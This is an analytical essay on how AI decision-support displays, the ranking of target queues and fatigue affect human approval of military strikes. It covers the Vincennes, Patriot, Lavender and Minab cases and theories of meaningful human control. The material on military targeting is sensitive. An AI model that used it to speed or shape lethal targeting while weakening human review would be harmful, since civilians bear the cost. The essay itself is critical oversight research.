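| Effect | If approving is easy | If holding back is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More mistakes of both kinds | More mistakes of both kinds |
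| Drift to the easy default | More approvals | Fewer approvals |
| Previous case, if the officer reverses | Rejection after approvals, approval after rejections | The same |
| Previous case, if the officer repeats | Runs of approvals or rejections | The same |
| Missing rare errors | More approvals | More approvals, though effort works against them |
| Widening the idea of a wrong label | Fewer approvals, though effort works against this | Fewer approvals |
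| Widening the idea of a threat | More approvals | More approvals, though effort works against them |

An accurate system with easy approval is the most worrying combination, because drift and the low-prevalence effect then both make the officer more likely to approve a wrong label. A harder approval step would counter the drift, but the officer would still expect most labels to be right and might miss a rare wrong one even with the file open.

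### Which records have random order

Only some of these records can separate the effect of the order from differences between the cases:

| Record | What set the order | Close to random? |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | Lawyers' arrival or the prison service, depending on the account | Partly, since later prisoners had fewer lawyers |
| Appointments with American doctors | Patients and clinic schedules | No |
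| Israeli army clinics | When soldiers came | No |
| Asylum cases | Random assignment to judges, who heard cases in the order of filing | Fairly, for neighbouring cases |
| Swedish advice line | Calls as they came in | Yes, among nurses working at the same time |

The asylum records cover 357 judges in 45 courts. Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in the quality of cases over time by tracking the approval rates of other judges in the same court. American patients who came later in the day were healthier and had shorter appointments. Neprash and Barnett adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any missing from the records, such as how much pain each patient was in.

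The records in which the order of cases is most trustworthy show small effects or none. The large effects come from the parole study, where the order is disputed, and they fell by about half when researchers collected new data. These results give reason to expect modest effects in targeting, but not to assume there are none.

No published study seems to have followed reviewers of strike nominations through a shift. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including 13 from health care, five from financial analysis and two from courts, but none on military targeting. The closest military record comes from the Israeli clinics, where doctors were deciding about sick leave and referrals.

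A headquarters could produce the missing evidence by copying the Swedish comparison. At each handover, the outgoing and incoming officers would work side by side for an hour and receive nominations at random from the same queue. About 290 decisions from each group would give a good chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent approval. Analysts would later need to determine which labels were correct, because a tired officer who approves more nominations is not necessarily making more mistakes.

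### Breaks, quotas and planted test cases

The evidence that breaks improve decisions is weak. Parole rates rose after meals, but the Swedish nurses decided much the same way before and after a break. Breaks may still be worth having for the officers' sake. During a ten-minute break, an officer misses six or seven checks of 90 seconds each. Under approval by exception, strikes on the unchecked nominations go ahead unless a colleague takes over the screen.

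Quotas could make approval depend on a nomination's place in the queue even if the officer never tires. Neither the parole nor the asylum records support this explanation. Parole judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, but a judge filling a quota would have become stricter. A headquarters could still easily create a quota. If it expects 30 approvals from 40 nominations, an officer who has already rejected ten must approve all the rest, however weak they are. A shortage of missiles has the opposite effect, because late nominations must be stronger to get one of the last few.

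Planted test cases deal with the rarity of errors more directly. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the laboratory, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people's miss rates low when they went back to searching for rare targets.

Suppose 10 of 100 real nominations have wrong labels, and a headquarters adds 10 more with deliberately wrong labels. The officer then sees 20 wrong labels in 110 nominations. If that keeps detection at 80 percent instead of 60, two fewer wrongful strikes go through, and the extra checking takes 15 minutes. The planted cases also make it possible to measure the detection rate, which cannot be calculated from the approval log. If an officer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 72 and 88 percent.

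The software must remove every planted case before it can reach a weapon, even if a connection fails. The planted cases should also resemble the software's real mistakes, such as identifying a milk tanker as a launcher under a tarpaulin. If officers learn to recognise the planted cases, they may catch all of them and still miss the real errors.

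## Evidence from targeting and air-defence systems in use

A headquarters could plant test cases to measure the errors its officers miss. No armed force seems to have published such measurements, and much of what outsiders know about systems in use comes from inquiries into attacks that went wrong.

Investigators can often establish what a screen displayed, who read it and what they did next, but they cannot rerun the event with a different screen. Because they start from a disaster, they also seldom count the good decisions people made with the same display. If a headquarters struck a milk tanker from row 1 of its queue, it would seem to have trusted the ranking too much, even if it had made two errors in 200 strikes from row 1 and four in 50 from row 30. At those rates, row 1 would be much safer to pick from, but an inquiry into the tanker would probably not collect the figures.

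### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, the radar and software that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but several crew members remembered an aircraft descending towards the ship and speeding up.

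The name "F-14" came from a person, not the software. A *transponder* answers radar signals with a code, and one operator reported a code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes contain no such code from the airliner. Investigators thought the operator's equipment was still reading replies from around the airport, which military aircraft also used, after the airliner had left. Someone announced a possible F-14, and later reports from the crew described an attack. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

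Some commentators say the Vincennes crew rejected correct machine data. Fogarty's team gave them grounds for this by concluding that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Others say the crew anchored on the label "F-14". The investigators' own explanation is closer to the second view, since they thought stress and fixation had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

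Some of the crew may never have taken in the correct altitude, so it may be inaccurate to say that they rejected it. The large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude. Operators could read it as a number on small console displays, but they had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Fox, Stephenson and colleagues describe another feature of Aegis in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*. The system can reassign the numbers that identify radar contacts, but an operator may still remember a contact's old number. The airliner's number did change, because the Vincennes and another ship had numbered it separately and the system kept the other ship's number. If a crew member on the Vincennes then asked about the old number, they could have received accurate data about a different aircraft and been misled despite trusting the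 system completely.

The investigation therefore supports one claim about presentation, that the main screens left out the most important fact. It is conjecture that an arrow marked "climbing" would have stopped the launch, or that the change of number misled anyone whose judgment affected it. A record of which number each operator typed, when the altitude appeared and what the operator then said aloud would distinguish between these explanations.

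Better screens might not have been enough. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that, after more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that marginally skilled operators cannot build an adequate picture of a situation, no matter how sophisticated their equipment is.

### Patriot, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, and that the other nine hit real ballistic missiles.

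The two crews seem to have worked under different rules. British investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and launched because they believed a missile was coming at them. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the launchers that hit the F/A-18 were in automatic mode and fired when the crew brought them to readiness. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot from a fully automated philosophy towards a "man-in-the-loop" one. That change might have helped in the F/A-18 case, but a human had already approved the shot at the Tornado.

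Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, traces both to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and argues that the operators did what the Army had taught them. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this finding did not make it into training or procedures. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Training consisted largely of drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions.

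This account is persuasive about the organisation but gives less direct evidence about the two crews. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked for the study because he already saw "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley's team set out to explain how that trust had developed and did not reconstruct each operator's actions step by step.

It is also debatable whether the crews showed automation bias, because they may have had no way to tell that the classification was wrong. A crew that did not know Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and had a minute to avoid being hit, may have reasoned well from what it knew.

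Such mistakes were likely because aircraft sorties far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. If the software mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, that would produce two false missiles alongside nine real ones. With only 11 engagements, the long-run share of engagements that were mistaken could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

Crews received a definite classification with no indication of how often it was wrong. A reliability figure might have changed either outcome, but that is conjecture. To find out, researchers would need a record of every track that the software labelled a missile during the war, including those the crews declined to shoot, and how long each crew took to decide. The record would show whether crews often refused false labels, which would make the two disasters lapses in a process that usually worked, or refused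 none, in which case their approval was no safeguard against the software's errors.

The Army found it hard to train crews to question the Patriot system. Hawley and Mares describe a unit that prepared to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events but did not reach its performance goals. Hawley and Mares want operators to avoid both blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust of it, which is harder to teach than a set procedure.

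### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long people review AI target recommendations comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation drew on six intelligence officers and examined Lavender, a system used in the war in Gaza that reportedly rated residents from 1 to 100. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as a stamp of approval. The sources said reviewers mostly just confirmed that the target was a man, and that a manual check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time.

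The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

Both accounts could be partly true. A rule can require an independent examination that busy officers skip, and the 20 seconds may cover only the last step after someone else's longer review. The figure comes from anonymous testimony about the early weeks of the war and mainly concerns suspected low-ranking militants, so it should not be generalised to all Israeli targeting. In the experiments by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, Israeli personnel were warier of a system's nominations than of an analyst's, but they did not have a queue of proposed targets to approve.

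What a reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose 100 nominations include ten men whom the software has wrongly marked as militants. A reviewer who only confirms that each target is male will miss all ten, whether each check takes 20 seconds or two minutes.

The officers' account is better evidence about the cut-off rating than about ranking. They said commanders changed the rating at which a person became a target, and that at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people. A reviewer who sees only names may not notice that a lower cut-off has added weaker cases. The idea that the order of the list, or the sight of a high rating, made officers approve faster is conjecture.

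Public figures on approval are scarce. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war and that the military attacked half of them. Commanders may have lacked the time or aircraft to attack the rest, so this isn't an approval rate. Rejections and review times, broken down by rating, would be much more informative. If officers rejected people rated just above the cut-off no more often than people with the highest ratings, they were probably not using the rating to decide whom to check.

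### Ranked targets in the war with Iran

Reports on the 2026 war with Iran describe ranking more directly. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Maven suggested targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior U.S. officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Reuters reporting cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) indicates that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 U.S. strikes.

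When a list ranks targets by importance, a site with an outdated record can appear at the top because it would be very important if the record were still true. The public accounts do not establish how many rows of the list an officer saw at once, whether scores appeared beside them, or whether officers could re-sort the list. There is good evidence that Maven ranked targets, but the claim that its ranking changed what commanders approved is conjecture.

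Review times are even less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said that AI tools turn processes that took hours or days into seconds and that humans always make the final decision to shoot. He was referring to the time taken to sift data, not the time a person spends on review. By 11 March U.S. forces had hit 5,500 targets in 12 days, or about 460 a day, but we cannot work out the review time from that pace without knowing how many people did the reviewing. Ten people each spending eight hours a day on the final review would have had about ten minutes per target, while 100 people would have had about an hour and three-quarters.

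People checked targets in at least one earlier stage. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes reviewers who check each preselected target 24 to 48 hours before an attack. A former official told the Post that a three-star commander usually decides whether to approve a target after legal advisers have reviewed it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Just Security, a law and policy site,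 notes that the naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target.

Satellite images showed that a wall had separated the school from the base since about 2015, and a play area was visible by 2017. The school was nevertheless on a U.S. target list. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was listed as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the military had confused the two.

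A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike on a school in Iran and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council later found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described growing pressure to publish the military's findings. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review was also delayed.

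The findings were still unpublished in late October, leaving AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article reports retired general David Petraeus's opinion that a human made the final decision.

Other accounts disagree about AI's role. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list over many years and missed the changes in the images. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the New York Times reported that this strike did not necessarily involve Maven's tools that run on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but carried it into decisions faster and with less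 checking.

That last argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI shortened the checks on this particular building, which nobody has officially established. The accounts could also both be true, since people could have entered the wrong record years ago and software could have moved it up the queue in February. Even if people are to blame for the record, a ranking could still have affected how closely anyone looked at it.

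Albergotti reports that reviewers checking targets commonly request an automated comparison of old and new images only if they notice something odd. An outdated record that looks normal therefore doesn't get the comparison that could expose it. Suppose a list has 5,000 entries, of which 50 are out of date, and reviewers notice something wrong with 20 of those. The other 30 outdated entries stay on the list. If software instead compared images for every entry, caught 45 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the 4,950 current entries, people would have about 144 entries to examine by hand and would miss five outdated ones.

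No presentation feature has been proven to have played a role at Minab. The age of the evidence deserves investigation, because a label based on a ten-year-old assessment looks the same as one based on last week's images unless the screen also gives the date. Palantir's brochure for its targeting board mentions warnings about ageing intelligence, but it isn't publicly known whether one appeared in this case. The log for this entry could answer much of the question if it contains the date of the last image, the entry's rank, who opened it, how long they spent on it, and any request for a comparison.

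### What the logs would have to contain

Even if a military published approval rates by rank, they would not be enough to measure the effect of ranking. As in ordinary click records, the higher-ranked items would also tend to be the stronger ones. It would be fairer to compare the last row on the first screen with the first row below it. Their scores are almost equal, so a large gap in approvals between them is probably due to where the screen ends.

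A busy headquarters that received 460 nominations a day in lists of 40 would get 11 or 12 such pairs daily. Detecting a drop in approval from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 pairs, which it would collect in about 25 days.

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Senate committee's June draft calls for records of target selection. Those records would be more useful if they also showed the officer's screen at the moment of approval, including the sorting rule and any box already ticked. They would also need to include the nominations that nobody opened, which a log of approvals and rejections leaves out.

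## Whether a framed choice is still the commander's own

Suppose the logs did preserve the officer's screen, and researchers could work out what each officer would have done with a different one. Two officers read the same evidence about the truck under the trees, which is in row 3 of the queue, and both approve the strike. The first would have approved it in any row, but the second would have rejected it in row 30. Their log entries are identical. Even complete data would not settle whether the second officer's decision was really that officer's own.

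The question matters legally because the law requires a commander's judgement. An attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and lawyers compare the result with what a reasonable commander would have decided on the same information. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, asks whether commanders who use decision-support systems keep "cognitive autonomy" over this weighing. If software produces a casualty estimate early in planning, a commander may stay close to that number even when new information supports a different one.

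### The argument in five steps

The case that framing takes a decision away from a commander runs as follows:

1. A decision belongs to the person who makes it only if it depends on that person's reasons.
2. A framing effect makes a decision depend on something that is not a reason, such as the truck's row.
3. So if a frame settles a decision, the decision does not belong to the person who made it.
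4. Targeting displays settle some decisions in this way.
5. So some of the strikes that commanders approve are not their own decisions.

The claim about reasons is too strict if it rules out every other influence, because mood and tiredness affect most decisions and people still own them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin, and who has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. It is more plausible that a decision must respond well enough to the person's reasons, or that the person must knowingly have let something else decide.

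A target's row in the list can be a reason to choose it, because rank can carry information about the target and an officer may have good grounds to follow a commander's priorities. The concern remains when the officer already has that information and the row still affects the choice.

It is also hard to tell which decisions depended on the frame. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 trucks when the trucks appear near the top of the list and 60 of the same 100 when they appear near the bottom, and no truck loses its approval by moving up. Officers would then approve 60 trucks in either position, 30 in neither, and ten only near the top. Ten of the 70 approvals therefore depended on the frame, but an experiment that compares groups of officers cannot identify which ten. So a commander could accept the whole argument and still deny that it applies to any particular strike.

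It is unclear whether targeting displays determine commanders' decisions. Once hotel shoppers had opened a hotel's page, its rank had no detectable effect on whether they booked it, but no one has tested whether the same is true of target queues.

The argument also does not cover strikes made under approval by exception on targets whose files nobody opened. The commander can own the choice of that rule, but choosing it is not a judgement about any particular target. The decision to strike that target is therefore not the commander's own, however the recommendation was framed.

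### The staff officer frames too

A staff officer who briefs a commander also has to present the options in some order, and may open with the one the staff prefers and include a weak alternative that makes it look better. *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, makes the general point with the example of a cafeteria, which has to put some food first. Framing alone therefore cannot stop a choice from being the commander's own, because otherwise no commander would ever have been the author of a strike.

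Armies also framed choices with numbers before they had AI. Dorsey describes the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. It is an anchor that an institution sets by policy. Dorsey sees AI as the next step in this habit of turning judgements into numbers.

One answer is that a software frame differs from a human briefer's because it is hidden and uniform and can spread at scale. A commander may know that the colonel giving the briefing always favours artillery, and can ask why that option came first, but an officer looking at a queue may not know how it was sorted or whom to ask. Staff officers also have different habits, whereas a single template pushes everyone the same way. Suppose a frame shifts approvals by five percentage points. Over 10,000 nominations, the effects roughly cancel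 if half the briefers lean towards strikes and half against, but a single template that leans towards strikes adds 500 approvals.

Those 500 approvals are a strong reason to regulate the template, but they do not make any single officer less the author of the decision. An officer swayed by a list is no more swayed than one swayed by a colonel's briefing. Uniformity and scale affect how much harm a frame can do and how much power its designer has. The only difference that bears on authorship is how much the list or the briefing hides, and that is a matter of degree, since a colonel can conceal a motive and a screen can display its sorting rule in a line of text.

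### When a nudge bypasses judgement

Putting the truck in row 3 can be what Thaler and Sunstein call a nudge, because it doesn't change the officer's options or economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein think nudges respect freedom because people can still choose otherwise.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that a nudge can weaken people's control over their choices even when it leaves every option open. Many nudges work through flaws in how people decide, such as inertia or a tendency to stay close to the first number they see. When these nudges succeed, the choice partly reflects the tactics of the person who arranged it as well as the chooser's own evaluation. Hausman and Welch contrast this with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and arguments to weigh. They also reject the defence that nudging is acceptable because something will always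 influence a choice, since unintended influence does not put the chooser under another person's control.

That last point does not fit targeting software neatly, because a designer who sorts by time of detection may not intend to get the truck approved. If the problem is control by another person, an accidental frame does not harm autonomy. But the second officer's approval depended on the truck's row, whether or not anyone intended that.

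In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), Yashar Saghai proposes that an influence leaves people in control if they can easily resist it, whatever the motives behind it. They must be able to notice the pressure and hold back from what it prompts them to do, and their circumstances must not make either hard. Saghai distinguishes nudges, which meet this standard, from stronger influences that do not.

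The test gives different answers for different parts of a targeting screen:

| Feature | Can the officer notice it? | Can the officer hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" already ticked | Yes | Yes, with time to untick it |
| Several veto windows open at once | Yes | Often not, because time runs out |
| Sorting rule that the screen does not state | Only by asking | Yes, once the officer knows |
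| Score shown before the video | Yes | Doubtful |

The score is the hard case because it can change what the officer believes. If a score of 0.88 raises an officer's estimate that a truck is a launcher from 70 to 85 percent, the officer now thinks it is a launcher and doesn't feel pressured. Saghai's test is whether people could refuse what they do not want, so it works badly when the influence has already changed what they want.

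Knowing about a ranking's influence is not always enough to resist it, since alerts removed only part of the effect in the voting studies. An officer who could resist the order of the queue on a quiet morning may be unable to when ten nominations arrive together, so the same display can bypass the officer's judgement in one decision but not in another.

### Two officers and one truck

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), give a more exact account of when an action is someone's own. It requires *guidance control*, which means that the process that led to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. It does not require that the person could have acted differently.

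A process responds to reasons if, across a broad enough range of situations, it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and could act on them. Fischer and Ravizza ask more of recognising reasons than of acting on them. The person must see reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, but it is enough that the process would sometimes lead them to act on such a reason. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to. The test is to keep the process fixed, change the facts and see what happens:

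| Change to the case | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approves | Approves |
| The truck is in row 30 | Approves | Rejects |
| A clinic stands next to the truck | Rejects | Rejects |
| The video plainly shows a milk tanker | Rejects | Rejects |

Given these answers, the second officer's process responds to reasons, because the officer notices the clinic and the tanker and acts on them, and the row matters only when the evidence is close. If the officer would have approved an ordinary milk tanker because it was in row 3, the process would not respond to reasons, and the approval would hardly be a decision about the truck.

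A row's effect can be measured by how much it changes the evidence an officer requires. Suppose the second officer requires an 80 percent chance of a launcher near the bottom of the list but accepts 72 percent near the top. If the officer believes the scores, the row then affects the decision only for the nine of the 40 nominations that fall between these figures. If the display lowered the threshold near the top to 60 percent, the row would affect the decision for 23 of the 40.

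One objection is that this comforts the officer but not the people near the truck. The second officer can explain why the strike was reasonable, but cannot give a reason for approving it rather than rejecting it, because that choice depended on the row. But the same is true of many close decisions made without a frame. If an officer's values leave a strike and a delay equally defensible, something trivial has to decide between them, and either choice would be the officer's own.

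The objection is much stronger if the officer has a firm standard. An officer who believes that nobody should strike below 80 percent, but approves a truck at 75 because it was listed near the top, has unknowingly broken a personal rule and acted against their own values. The legal presumption of civilian status also limits how freely an officer can decide close cases.

Ownership, the other part of guidance control, requires people to have taken responsibility for the way they decide. They must believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list "strong nudging" among the things that can break ownership, along with subliminal persuasion and brainwashing. They do not say how strong a nudge must be, and showing a target as a row on a list seems a much weaker influence than brainwashing.

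A practical test would be to tell the second officer afterwards that they would not have approved the truck if it had been in row 30. The officer might reply that the list follows the commander's priorities and that they relied on it deliberately, as with the coin, or might call the approval a mistake. An officer who calls it a mistake is still the author of the decision, because the decision responded to the clinic and the tanker, but a weaker author than the first officer. Sensitivity to order generally weakens authorship, and removes it only when a target's row can outweigh evidence that the officer considers decisive.

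### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's account, which covers individual people, to a whole system of operators, software and screens. They propose two necessary conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons whose supporters want more than a person who presses a button. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that adding a human guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale beyond human ability. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the way a system presents information can itself cause bias.

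The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In that theory, an officer knows that children are at a target only if the officer's method would report children if they were there and not otherwise. A correct report is not enough, because it might be correct by luck.

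Their example is a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The second officer's use of the list has a similar fault, because approving what is near the top works well only while the software puts good nominations there. If an update sorts the list by time of detection, with the latest first, the officer will approve the most recent detections regardless of their quality.

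The reasons that matter for tracking can be those of designers, legislators or commanders, and need not belong to the person who approves the strike. A queue that follows a general's priorities could therefore meet the condition even if the officer working through it never thinks about them. Meaningful human control does not guarantee that the choice is the officer's own, because the army may control the strike well while the officer who approved it contributes almost nothing. A well-controlled strike can also be wrong, because a well-controlled system can pursue bad goals.

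The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it properly and can answer for it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study on doctors' attitudes to decision support, quotes the requirement as one of "a proper moral understanding". Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

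For targeting, the earlier moment might be the start of a shift. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their working environment will let them do what they ought to. An officer could likewise ask how the list is sorted, what the scores mean and how many nominations to expect. Officers who could have asked but did not bear some responsibility for how the list's order later affects their choices. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible, and an officer who asks and gets no answer has a good excuse.

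### Who answers for the sorting rule

In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells a traveller, Jim, to pick one prisoner to shoot, or the captain will have them all shot. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the captain a choice architect, which might suggest that responsibility for the truck passes to whoever set the sorting rule.

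The comparison is weak for most targeting software. The captain leaves Jim only terrible options and enforces them with a threat, while the officer can reject the truck. The designer also usually does not know which trucks will appear. The comparison becomes stronger as the officer has fewer options, for instance if the screen has no way to keep watching and a superior punishes every delay.

One person can also become responsible without making another less so. The officer answers for approving the truck on the evidence available. The person who set the order of the nominations answers for a foreseeable effect on many approvals, and so does the commander who gave one officer 40 nominations and time to review 12. If a vendor shipped a default order that the armed force never examined, both failed to question it. If the officer chose to sort by score, the order is part of the officer's own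 method.

Tracing can fail completely if nobody knows how the order of the targets affects the commander's choice. Research on web search gives designers reason to expect that rank will matter, but they cannot know how much without tests on target queues. A force could then name a person responsible for every part of the system and still have nobody with the understanding that tracing requires. Testing the order's effect before the system is used would provide that understanding.

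Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, shows that armed forces already hold people responsible for things they do not directly control. The U.S. Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. The pilot watches and remains responsible. Kahn expects militaries to write similar rules for accidents with autonomous systems, as they have for ships that run aground. Such rules settle who must answer for the outcome, but the pilot still does not choose the aircraft's angle. A targeting rule could likewise make an officer answerable for a decision that the display largely determined.

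Public blame is an unreliable guide to who was in control. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which people read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist but endanger a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, although the pilot had the same control over both choices. They blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Officers who expect more blame for cancelling a strike than for launching it have a reason to approve strikes that is unrelated to the target.

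### Feeling in control

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having caused something, and psychologists can measure it by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together than they really are, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues let volunteers press a key to give another volunteer a mild electric shock, or take money from them, for a small payment. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter ordered them to do it or not. A tone followed each key press, and the volunteers estimated the delay. They gave longer estimates under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. In a 2018 follow-up,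 *Only Giving Orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard found that people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to give the shock than when they gave it themselves. The same may be true of commanders, who approve strikes that others carry out.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards caution. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted with the AI's advice. They also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Their time estimates showed no such drop and suggested a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases.

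The two measures therefore gave conflicting results for the same people. Time estimates measure the link between a key press and what follows it, which is a narrow part of responsibility. The task also offered only two answers, attack or not. *Robots in the moral loop* makes the same criticism of earlier experiments on machine advice, most of which used short encounters and left no room for intermediate choices.

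Neither measure would show whether a decision was someone's own. That depends on how the decision would have changed if the reasons had been different, which people judge poorly by introspection. The second officer may feel fully in control, because nothing about row 3 feels like pressure. In an experiment on product reviews, people often underestimated how much an AI summary had affected them. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order may feel like a mere instrument, but that feeling does not remove the soldier's responsibility.

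Feelings of responsibility still matter in practice because cadets who feel less responsible may check recommendations less. A display that reduces the feeling could also make officers more easily swayed by its framing. The 2025 experiment did not test whether feeling less responsible has these effects.

### What the rules cover

The U.S. directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it does not cover headquarters software that only ranks targets. Kahn thinks the phrase was chosen deliberately and can apply to the full range of military AI, and argues that merely putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support. They would require one named person to be accountable for each engagement that relies on AI recommendations, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and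 legal reviews of the software as a means of warfare.

The second officer could meet all of these requirements. A named person reviewed the file carefully and the software passed its legal review, but the target's position in the list still determined the decision. A rule aimed at framing would have to require testing whether approvals change when the order changes.

The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's phrase into law and require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a commander approved a target because of its rank on the list, the repository would include that approval only if someone counted the list as a failure even though it had worked as intended.

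The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding text that the United States launched, is broader because it covers military AI in general. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Training may solve only part of the problem if it works no better than the alerts to voters did.

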